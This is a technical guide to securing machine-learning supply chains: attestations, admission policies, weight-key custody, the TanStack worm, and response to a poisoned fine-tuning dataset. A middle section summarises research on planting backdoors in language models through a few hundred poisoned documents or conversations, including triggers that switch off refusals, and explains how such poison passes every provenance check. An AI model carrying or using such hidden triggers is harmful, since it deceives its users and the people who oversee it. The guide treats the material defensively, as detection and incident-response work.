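To repeat all these checks, the team's customers would need the training record, which describes a private dataset. The team can instead give them a verification summary attestation (VSA), a verifier's signed statement that an artifact met a named policy. The VSA contains the artifact's digest, the verifier's identity, the policy, the time and the result. It can also list the digests of the attestations that the verifier used.

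The simplest rule for using a verification summary, given by Google (2022), is to accept an artifact if a trusted party has verified its digest under the expected package name. In the in-toto demonstration, the customer's program checks the summary's signature, type and result, compares the digest with the file, and rejects a summary older than a set limit, such as 24 hours. With a short limit, customers soon notice when the verifier withdraws its approval. However, if the verifier is down for two days, servers with a 24-hour limit cannot restart their models.

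The demonstration's program also rejects a file whose digest matches but whose name differs. This is stricter than in-toto's specification, which matches subjects by digest alone. If a customer renamed the team's weights file, the program would reject it even though its contents were unchanged.

A customer should check which policy the verifier applied, because "PASSED" could mean that the model met six rules or only one. The SLSA levels in the summary don't cover safety tests or licences. The policy's web address doesn't reliably identify the rules either, because the team could change what is published there. Since version 1.1, SLSA has recommended including the policy's digest in the summary.

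Leaving optional settings blank can also undermine the check. Gradle's *VerificationSummary Policy* describes a rule for accepting VSAs in which the verifier's name and the policy's address are required, but the signing keys and the result are optional. If an engineer leaves the result blank, any result matches, so a signed summary of a failed check satisfies the rule. Without a list of keys, the verifier's name doesn't prove who signed the summary, because another signer could copy it.

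A VSA also requires customers to trust the verifier. If the team runs the verifier, the summary is the team's assessment of its own model. A customer who wants an independent assessment can ask an outside firm to run the policy with access to the private records. The Fritoto project publishes its 17 attestations with the program, so users can repeat the whole check, but the team could not publish its own attestations without exposing details of its dataset.

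### When evidence is missing

The team can enforce its rules strictly on its own fine-tune because it controls every system that signs. Strict enforcement is harder for a downloaded base model because many producers sign nothing. If the verifier rejects every model with missing evidence, the team may have no base model to use. If it only warns, an attacker can avoid a failed check by deleting the attestation, and engineers who see the same warning every day will stop reading it.

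Tan and colleagues propose a gate with a middle option, quarantine, in which the model stays on an isolated system until someone supplies the evidence or accepts the risk. The gate checks the file format, then checks any signatures and provenance, and then scans packages and model files. If an organisation already has tools that monitor running programs, the gate can use their findings too.

In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing and how to fix it, such as by converting the file to a safe format. The organisation can load the model in a sandbox, and the gate blocks the model if it starts unexpected programs or contacts outside servers.

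The gate receives training claims as signed in-toto attestations, and release claims as a CycloneDX bill of materials with scan reports and signatures attached. The paper's main table lists tools for each stage of a model's life, including safe file formats for stored models, SLSA and Sigstore for automated builds, and content filters for a running service. Because it does not match each tool to a threat, the next table does so, using the paper's description of the gate and its planned tests.

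| Threat | Controls at the gate | Planned test |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised software package | Package scan, provenance check | Repeat the 2022 PyTorch attack on a controlled package registry |
| Malicious file on a model hub | Ban on unsafe formats, file scan, optional sandbox run | Known malicious files from Hugging Face |
| Forged or missing provenance | Signature check, then quarantine | No separate test |
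| Backdoored model | Quarantine and human review | Models with planted backdoors |

Tan and colleagues have not yet run any of these tests. They plan to measure delays, false alarms and how many quarantine records contain usable advice, and to report coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires. Coverage could overstate how well the gate detects backdoors, because any model without provenance, backdoored or harmless, would trigger the rule on missing provenance. A fairer test would give the backdoored model complete and valid documentation.

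Quarantine is a sensible default for the team when a base model lacks an attestation. The team should reject its own fine-tune if the attestation is missing, because that means one of its own systems failed or someone bypassed it.

### Where to check

A team can run the verifier when it downloads a model, when its cluster accepts a request to run the model (called admission), or when the serving program loads the files.

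| Point | What speaks for it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Keeps malicious files out of the network and needs only one check per model | Later changes to the files, and models that arrive by another route |
| Admission | One policy covers every team, and a bad model never starts | Files that are not part of the request, and anything that happens after the start |
| Loading | Covers the bytes that are about to run | Nothing before loading; it also slows each start, and every serving program needs its own check |

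The team can combine these choices by applying all six rules once, before release, and having the verifier sign a VSA. The team then needs only a quick check of the VSA and the digests at admission and loading.

Many organisations run their services on Kubernetes, a program that distributes containers across a cluster of servers. Kubernetes starts containers in groups called pods. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces the Model Validation Operator, which works as follows:

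1. An engineer writes a configuration with the location of the model, the location of its signature, and the signer to expect.
2. The engineer adds a label to each pod that should have its model checked.
3. When someone creates a labelled pod, the operator adds a small container that runs before the others.
4. That container checks the model with the model-signing tool. If the check fails, the pod does not start.

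The operator checks only the signature, so it covers only the part of rule 1 about the manifest's signer and none of the other five rules. It ignores pods without the label, and adding the label to an existing pod has no effect until someone recreates the pod. When Sigstore introduced the operator, each namespace (a division of a cluster) could have only one configuration, which is awkward for a team that uses models from two producers. Sigstore described the operator as alpha software. Red Hat's *RHSA-2026:50911* (2026), an advisory from 5 August, still labels Red Hat's version a "Tech Preview", which Red Hat's *Technology previews* describes as early access for testing and feedback.

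In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) goes further by using Kyverno, a general policy program for Kubernetes. Mikhalev packages each model as a container image that Kubernetes can attach to a pod as a folder. Kyverno accepts a model only if the request refers to it by digest, it comes from the site's own registry, and both the model and its AI bill of materials are signed with the site operator's key. The bill must also list an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence. One model had a valid signature from the right key, but the cluster refused it because its bill listed version 3 of the GPL.

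The team should tighten the licence rule before copying it, so that it requires an approved licence for every model in the bill. As printed, it accepts a bill if at least one model has an approved licence. If MIT were approved and GPL were not, a bill listing a GPL base model and an MIT adapter would still pass. The bill also records only the licence the operator declared, so someone still has to compare it with the producer's terms.

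### Changing the policy and making exceptions

An engineer who can both deploy a model and edit the policy can get any model accepted. The team should keep the policy under version control, require a second person to approve changes, and have the verifier accept only a signed version. The team should also apply the policy again just before deployment, because the rules or files may have changed since the model was approved.

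The Fritoto demonstration fetches its main policies from a code repository so that a running build cannot edit them. But the printed addresses do not specify a version, and the policies are unsigned to make them easier to read, so anyone who can change the repository can change the rules for the next build. AMPEL can use signed policies, and a real project should use them.

Some exceptions are unavoidable. The base model's producer published no provenance, so the team has approved its digest under rule 3 without it. The team should record that decision in the same way as other evidence:

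- Artifact: `a73f...21de`.
- Rule: provenance for base models.
- Reason: the producer publishes none; signature, scan and tests passed.
- Approved by: the head of security, on 2 November 2026.
- Expires: 2 May 2027.

Using the digest keeps the exception from applying to the producer's next release. When the exception expires, someone must check again whether provenance has become available. The team should decide beforehand what will happen if it hasn't. Blocking new deployments is usually reasonable, but stopping a running service could do more harm than the missing record, so the team may prefer to warn the service's owner a month ahead.

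Fritoto's release has two kinds of exceptions. A scanner found two known vulnerabilities planted for the demonstration, and the project signed a statement for each that Fritoto is not affected. AMPEL reads these statements and ignores the two findings, but it would still stop the release if the scanner found a third. The project also switched off a rule on the source of the compiler image, because the image's attestation lacks the necessary field. The printed policy gives no expiry date for this setting, `"enforce": "OFF"`, so the rule could easily stay off after the supplier adds the field.

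Switching rules off is more useful at the start. If the team enforced all six rules on the first day, it would probably stop services that have run safely for months. A gradual introduction could go like this:

1. Log what each rule would have rejected, without blocking anything, for about a month.
2. Fix the common causes, such as a job that does not sign its output, and write exceptions for the rest.
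3. Enforce the rules for new models.
4. Enforce them for all models, from a date announced in advance.

The team can also expand the check one namespace at a time. According to *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, Sigstore's admission program checks only namespaces that have opted in, unless an administrator configures it to check all namespaces that haven't opted out. Opting in suits a trial, but opting out is better for enforcement because the check then covers a new namespace even if nobody remembers to label it.

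### Withholding the key to the weights

A cluster's administrator can switch off its admission check. This matters little while the team runs its own model, but if the team licenses the fine-tuned weights to a hospital to run on the hospital's own servers, the hospital's administrators could copy the weights or run them without the filters.

Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification that OPAQUE released in September 2026, ties the policy to a decryption key. The team would give the hospital encrypted weights and a manifest that lists the approved serving software by its measurements, the digests that a processor reports in a hardware attestation. Both the team and a custodian, which runs the service that holds the key, sign the manifest. *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (Agentic AI Foundation) and *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec,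 2026) describe how the service releases the key. The exchange is much like the one that would protect the team's dataset during outsourced fine-tuning, but the secret is the model's key. The serving software must answer a single-use challenge with signed evidence from the processor, and from the GPU if the policy requires it. The key service compares the measurement with the manifest and checks whether anyone has revoked the hardware's certificates. If any check fails, it doesn't send the key.

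The key service must apply a manifest that was fixed before the request arrived. If it accepted whatever manifest came with the request, the hospital could write its own, with valid signatures from keys it had made itself.

Permission also expires, so the serving software must renew it at set intervals or stop serving and erase its key. The team can therefore withdraw a model with a serious flaw even from a customer's servers, which no signature check can do. But any outage of the key service that outlasts the interval also stops the hospital's model. Updates also need planning, because the hospital would lose access to the model if it installed a security patch before the team and custodian had approved the new measurement. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle*, part of a similar design, notes that changes to the measured software can change the decision about the key.

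OPAQUE reports running the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds, but the public example runs in ordinary software with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. When OPAQUE's Imran Siddique ran the example, it released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. The public test suite's 91 cases also use synthetic certificates and omit the GPU's cryptographic checks, so passing them all shows that the logic works but not that a particular server is secure.

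On real hardware, the weaknesses of hardware attestation would remain, including evidence forged with extracted keys. The team also has to review the serving program before approving its measurement, because the hospital can use any function in the program that exports the weights.

Unlike most of the tools above, WCM "protects the model from the customer", as Siddique puts it. The hospital still needs its own policy to decide whether the team's model is good enough to use. Withholding a key for the open-weight base model would achieve nothing, because anyone can already download it.

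### Common failures and how to find them

Most policy mistakes cause no error message, because the verifier accepts a model it should have refused. The team can find many of these mistakes by planting bad models on an isolated copy of its system.

| Failure | How it shows in a test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from the wrong party | A model signed with a throwaway key starts | List the accepted signers |
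| Right signer, wrong kind of claim | The verifier accepts a test score signed by the training cluster | List what each signer may claim |
| Check on a name instead of a digest | A different file uploaded under the same name starts | Refer to models by digest in every request |
| Evidence about another artifact | A test of the uncompressed weights satisfies the rule for the compressed ones | Compare the subject with the files that will run |
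| Failed check taken as approval | A signed summary marked "FAILED" satisfies the rule | Require the result "PASSED" |
| Old evidence | A test from last year satisfies the rule | Set a maximum age |
| Verifier failure treated as approval | Models still start while the verifier is switched off | Refuse by default when the check cannot run |
| Check that never ran | The cluster has more running models than recorded decisions | Check every namespace unless it has opted out |

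If workloads are blocked whenever the verifier fails, a verifier outage can also take down the service. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* still requires this for releasing model keys, so a workload gets no key if the evidence or the policy does not match. For ordinary deployments, the team could run two verifiers and keep an emergency procedure that needs two people and leaves a record. Testing the verifier will not expose an attacker who uses a stolen build identity, because the policy accepts that signer and permits the claim.

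The team should also check why the verifier refused each planted model. A model meant to test the licence rule might fail because of a mistyped registry address, and the licence rule could then be faulty without anyone noticing. Mikhalev's system starts seven pods daily and on every change, and compares each refusal with the rule the pod was built to violate. On 18 October 2026 it admitted the one good model and refused the other six, including one with no signature, one signed by a stranger and one with no bill of materials.

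## When a malicious artifact carries valid attestations

On 11 May 2026 attackers took over an automated release job for TanStack, a set of JavaScript libraries for building websites, and used the job's identity to publish malware with valid signatures and accurate provenance. The malware, Mini Shai-Hulud, is a worm that steals login credentials from the machines it reaches and uses them to publish infected versions of other packages.

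### How far the worm spread

TanStack's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), lists 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two for each, which all appeared on the npm registry within about six minutes. LiteLLM, a project that connects programs to many companies' models, reports in its *Security Update* that the worm affected over 170 npm packages and two Python packages in total.

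The attackers exploited a weakness in how TanStack had set up its automated jobs. Code proposed by an outsider could run with some of the project's privileges and leave files in a shared cache that the release job later used. The release job, whose script nobody had changed, loaded those files, and the attackers' code then took the short-lived login that the job uses to prove its identity and published the packages with it.

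The worm reached AI software through Mistral AI, a French model developer. The company's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) lists nine infected npm versions and one infected Python version, 2.4.6, of the library that programs use to call Mistral's models. The npm versions did no harm because the malicious code referred to a file that did not exist. The Python version searched for credentials as soon as a program on Linux imported it. The npm and Python versions were each online for roughly three hours. Mistral found that a developer's device had been involved and reported no effect on its infrastructure.

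According to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026), the upload of version 2.4.6 of Mistral's Python package bypassed the project's normal release process, and the repository has no tag, commit or release run for that version. A consumer who required provenance from that process would therefore have refused the package. TanStack's packages are a harder case because they came out of a hijacked release job and had valid provenance.

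### What the provenance said

Kurmi (2026), of StepSecurity, the company that detected the attack, reported the same day that the TanStack packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance, and other reports repeated that level. SLSA (2026) replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2.

The provenance correctly named GitHub's hosted machines as the builder, TanStack's repository as the source, and the release script on the main branch as the process. It had no entry for the attackers' code because the build platform had no information about that code.

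SLSA is right about the level, because Level 3 rules out both tampering with the cache and stealing the login. The mistake is easy to make because a valid signature does not establish a level. Under SLSA's guiding principles, an engineer examines a build platform and then decides the highest level to which its keys can be trusted. A policy that requires Level 3 therefore needs its own list of builders, with the highest level the consumer accepts from each.

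The table shows how several rules would have treated the malicious TanStack packages.

| Rule | Result | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from the expected builder, repository and script | Accepted | Everything it checks was true |
| Attested review of the source code | Probably accepted | The attackers did not need to change the code on the main branch |
| Builder at Level 3 | Refused | Also refuses genuine TanStack releases from the same process |
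| Release run ended successfully | Refused | Ordinary SLSA tools do not check this, and the result is known only after the run |
| Version at least a day old, with no security advisory | Refused | Delays urgent fixes too |
| Independent rebuild gives the same file | Refused | Works only if the build is repeatable |

Both runs that published malicious packages failed, because a test step detected a problem after the packages had gone out. SLSA estimates that an alert on packages published from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. A waiting period would also have worked, because OSV's advisory is dated 00:12 UTC on 12 May, less than five hours after the first malicious package appeared.

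Neither rule would stop a more careful attacker. According to SLSA, someone who controls the code inside a trusted builder can still produce provenance that meets every expectation, and "No amount of policy on the resulting attestation recovers from that". Moving to Level 3 blocks the route these attackers took, but it takes effort and requires more trust. On GitHub, a project currently reaches Level 3 by calling a shared build script, so its users have to trust whoever controls that script.

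The team's training cluster could fail in the same way if its jobs share a folder. It would accurately record a scheduled job, the approved script and the approved dataset, even though an intruder's file had taken over the run. The team can separate the folders and also have its signing service sign the weights only after a run has ended successfully, which is safer than expecting every consumer to check the outcome.

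### Poisoned data in an honest training run

A model can also be malicious without anyone breaking into a system. If the dataset is already poisoned when the team takes its snapshot, an uncompromised cluster will train on it and sign an accurate record.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how little poisoned data an attacker needs. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

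Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained 36 of the models, including all those of the two larger sizes, on about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. The other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount per weight. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They then compared the model's output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger.

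The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly degraded text. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the team's situation. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is the same size as the team's model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally and did about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned models.

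The figure of 250 is not a universal threshold. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poisoning depends on the model's size and how far training has progressed.

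Later work, however, makes the threat look more practical. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors from poisoned pretraining data survived later training on clean data and that ordinary capability tests did not reveal them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated planting text on public web pages and estimated that some of it would pass developers' training-data filters. A base model's producer could therefore train on poisoned data without any dishonest employee or stolen password.

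Suppose that someone at the outside firm that labels the team's data slips 250 poisoned conversations into the 50,000 in the customer-support dataset. The team takes its snapshot afterwards, so `0c58...f6b2` is the correct digest of a poisoned dataset. Every later check then goes well:

- The training job compares the data it reads with the snapshot, and the digests match.
- The cluster signs a complete record with the right script, settings and base model.
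- The verifier finds `0c58...f6b2` on the list of approved datasets.
- An auditor who repeats the run gets the same weights, backdoor included.
- The safety test gives about the same failure rate as before, because none of its 2,000 items contains the trigger.

Scanning the weights file would not help either. The training record identifies the data but makes no claim that the data are harmless.

The team's best chance of finding the poisoned examples is to read some of the conversations. A reviewer who read 500 at random would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example, but would still have to recognise it. Reading samples is unlikely to help the base model's producer. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-weight model in the experiment would have trained on about 155 million documents, and a reviewer who read 10,000 would have less than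 a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

### What attestations are worth after a compromise

If a malicious package and a poisoned model both pass every check, one can reasonably question whether the checks are useful. Valid provenance may even do harm if consumers treat it as proof that an artifact is safe and stop looking for other evidence.

Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, argues that signing tools seem pointless while nothing is wrong because they are designed for when an attacker has already compromised part of the system. For example, The Update Framework (TUF), which protects the last step from a registry to a user's machine, uses separate keys for separate jobs. An attacker who breaks into the registry's online systems gets the least useful key, which has to stay online and can only confirm that the package list is still current. Adding a package to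 the list requires another key, and changing which keys are trusted requires several people with keys kept offline.

TUF might not have stopped the TanStack attack, because the stolen login belonged to a job that had permission to publish. Dividing the keys still limits the damage, because an intruder in the team's training cluster can sign false training records but not test results or releases.

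Accurate attestations also narrow the search for the cause, even when the package is malicious. With Mistral's Python package, the missing release run showed that the upload had come from outside the normal process, so investigators could concentrate on stolen credentials and developers' machines. TanStack's provenance pointed to the release process itself.

Valid attestations also identify a responsible party. If the labelling firm signs every batch it delivers, the team can trace a poisoned conversation to the firm, the batch and the date. The firm can then look for the account that submitted the conversation. A signature does not show whether the firm's employee was malicious or had their password stolen.

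Finally, dependency records show who is affected and who is not. LiteLLM could quickly tell its users that they were not affected by the infected Mistral library, because LiteLLM calls Mistral's service directly and never imports the library. An organisation without such records has to search its machines.

### One bad dataset, three models and seven copies

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 the labelling firm tells the team that an intruder has been using a stolen account since 18 October. One batch of conversations, `6a1f...c3e8`, is poisoned. The team has since fine-tuned three models on the support dataset and is serving seven copies of them, one on a hospital's own servers. The digests are again made up.

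| Fine-tuned model | Compressed weights | Served copies |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support, `4be1...90c7` | `f38a...02d5` | Website, mobile app, hospital |
| Email drafting, `b7d2...61fa` | `19ce...e740` | Sales office, billing office |
| Call summaries, `e05a...3c84` | `83b6...5d1f` | Telephone desk, archive |

The response has seven steps:

1. Identify the bad digests. The team starts with the batch, `6a1f...c3e8`, and confirms that it contains the conversations the firm described.
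2. Find every descendant. The team looks for records that list a bad digest as an input, adds the outputs of those records to the list, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The batch leads to the snapshot, the snapshot to three fine-tuned models, those to three compressed files, and those to three service manifests. With the batch, that makes 11 bad digests. The deployment log then shows the seven places where the models run.
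3. Withdraw trust from the signer from a stated time. The team stops accepting batches that the labelling firm signed on or after 18 October. It does not withdraw trust from the training cluster, which recorded accurately what it was given.
4. Block the bad digests. The team adds all 11 to a list that the verifier always refuses, then stops the running copies.
5. Rebuild. The team removes the batch, takes a new snapshot, and repeats the fine-tuning from the base model. Repeating it with the old inputs would reproduce the backdoor.
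6. Test again. Every new service gets a fresh safety test, because the old results apply to other digests.
7. Notify the people who use the models. The hospital needs the digests of the bad files, the dates between which it ran them, and the digest of the replacement.

The search in step 2 should also cover less obvious descendants, such as saved checkpoints, merged models and any dataset that contains output from one of the three models. A model trained on a poisoned model's answers might not have learned the backdoor, but the team should treat it as suspect until someone has examined it.

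The team should not follow the order too strictly. It can block the batch and the snapshot within minutes, before it knows what descends from them, and it should warn the hospital as soon as it finds the hospital's copy. Mistral published its advisory on 12 May, the day it removed the last infected packages, and kept updating the advisory until it closed the investigation two days later.

### Choosing the time and making the block work

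The cut-off should be the earliest time the attacker could have signed something, which is usually well before anyone noticed the attack. In its advisory, TanStack told users to return to versions published before 19:00 UTC on 11 May, about 20 minutes before the first malicious one. An early cut-off will reject some genuine work. If the labelling firm has delivered two other batches since 18 October, the team should quarantine them and accept each only after a review.

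A thief with a long-lived signing key can backdate signatures, so a cut-off date for trusting that key is useful only if the time of each signature comes from a source the thief cannot edit, such as a transparency log.

After an attack like TanStack's, there may be no long-lived key to revoke. The certificate behind each signature expires within minutes, and the genuine and malicious packages name the same release job. The consumer needs a rule that rejects signatures made by that job between a start time and an end time, with the end time set once the project has repaired its process. Known bad digests should stay blocked whatever their date, because an artifact made before the start time may still turn out to be malicious.

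Adding a line to the policy will not stop the six copies already running on the team's own servers, because an admission check acts only when a model starts. Someone has to stop them. Their signed summaries still read "PASSED", so the verifier must check the blocked list before accepting one. The team cannot stop the hospital's copy directly unless it has kept control of the decryption key and can refuse to renew it.

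Deleting the files from a registry is not enough either. npm could not immediately remove every malicious TanStack version, because its rules restrict removing packages that others depend on. Mistral told its users to check installed copies, container images, caches, private mirrors and the lockfiles that pin package versions. The team's equivalents are download folders on engineers' laptops, backups, and the read-only storage its servers load the weights from.

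If the poison was in a software package instead of the data, the rebuild has to start on clean machines with empty caches. SLSA recommends independent rebuilders, which compile the same source on their own systems, because a poisoned cache in the original system does not affect them. The team should also replace every password and key that the infected machines could read. Otherwise the attackers may be able to sign the rebuilt model too.

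Once the team has found the poisoned conversations, it can read the trigger in them and use it to test all three old models. It can also search its request logs to see whether anyone used the trigger on a live service. A model that ignores the known trigger is still not safe to restore, since the intruder may have planted another one.

Outside scrutiny makes the final notice more believable. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that the company finished its own investigation on 27 May and found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems. The company then gave Mandiant, a security company, access to its logs for an independent audit. Such an audit is possible only if the organisation has kept its logs.

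### Which missing record stops the search

The team found all seven copies because each record listed its inputs by digest. The next table shows what the same search would have found with one record missing.

| Missing record | Models found | Served copies found |
|---|---|---|
| List of batches in the snapshot | 0 of 3 | 0 of 7 |
| Training record for the email model | 2 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
| Conversion record for the email model | 3 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
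| Deployment log | 3 of 3 | 0 of 7, although the team knows which digests to look for |

The list of batches matters most, because without it the search would stop at the first step, and the team would have to look for the poisoned conversations in the contents of every dataset it had kept. The missing conversion record is harder to notice, since the team would find all three models and might believe it had finished. The two copies of the email model would keep running under a digest that nobody had connected with the dataset.

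Missing records in another organization's part of the supply chain cause the same problem. If the base model's producer announced that one of its pretraining datasets was poisoned, the team could not tell from its own records whether `a73f...21de` was trained on it, because the producer published no provenance. The team would have to ask the producer and decide what to do with all its fine-tunes in the meantime.

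### What GUAC adds

An engineer could follow the digests for three models with a short script, but a company with thousands of models and packages needs a database. GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition) is an open-source program, started by Kusari, Google and Purdue University, that collects supply-chain records and connects them in a graph. Each artifact is a point and each dependency is a line. *GUAC 1.0 is Now Available* (Patel, Lum and Torres-Arias, 2025) reports that the core functions became stable with version 1.0, while some other features remained experimental.

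According to CNCF's *Cloud Native Live GUAC 101*, GUAC takes in documents including bills of materials, SLSA attestations, vulnerability reports, and statements that a product is not affected by a particular vulnerability. Red Hat has since contributed Trustify, a similar tool focused on security and compliance, and OpenSSF describes the two as a single effort.

GUAC's *Reacting to a supply chain incident* explains how to use the graph after a compromise. An engineer marks a package, source or artifact as bad. A command then lists everything marked bad, and choosing an entry produces a diagram of the packages and artifacts that depend on it. Marking `6a1f...c3e8` could replace the team's repeated searches in step 2.

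The documentation's examples are a container tool and a Debian package, so GUAC may not follow every link from a dataset to a model. SLSA provenance is the safest format for those links because GUAC already reads it. The team may have to write its own connection for the deployment log. *TAIBOM* (2025) describes the Trusted AI Bill of Materials, which is aimed more directly at the links between datasets and models.

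GUAC can connect only the records it receives. If the email model's conversion record is missing, the diagram will leave out the two offices, with nothing to mark the gap. The team can look for such gaps before an incident by marking a harmless dataset as bad on a test copy of the graph and comparing the result with a list of all the models it is running.
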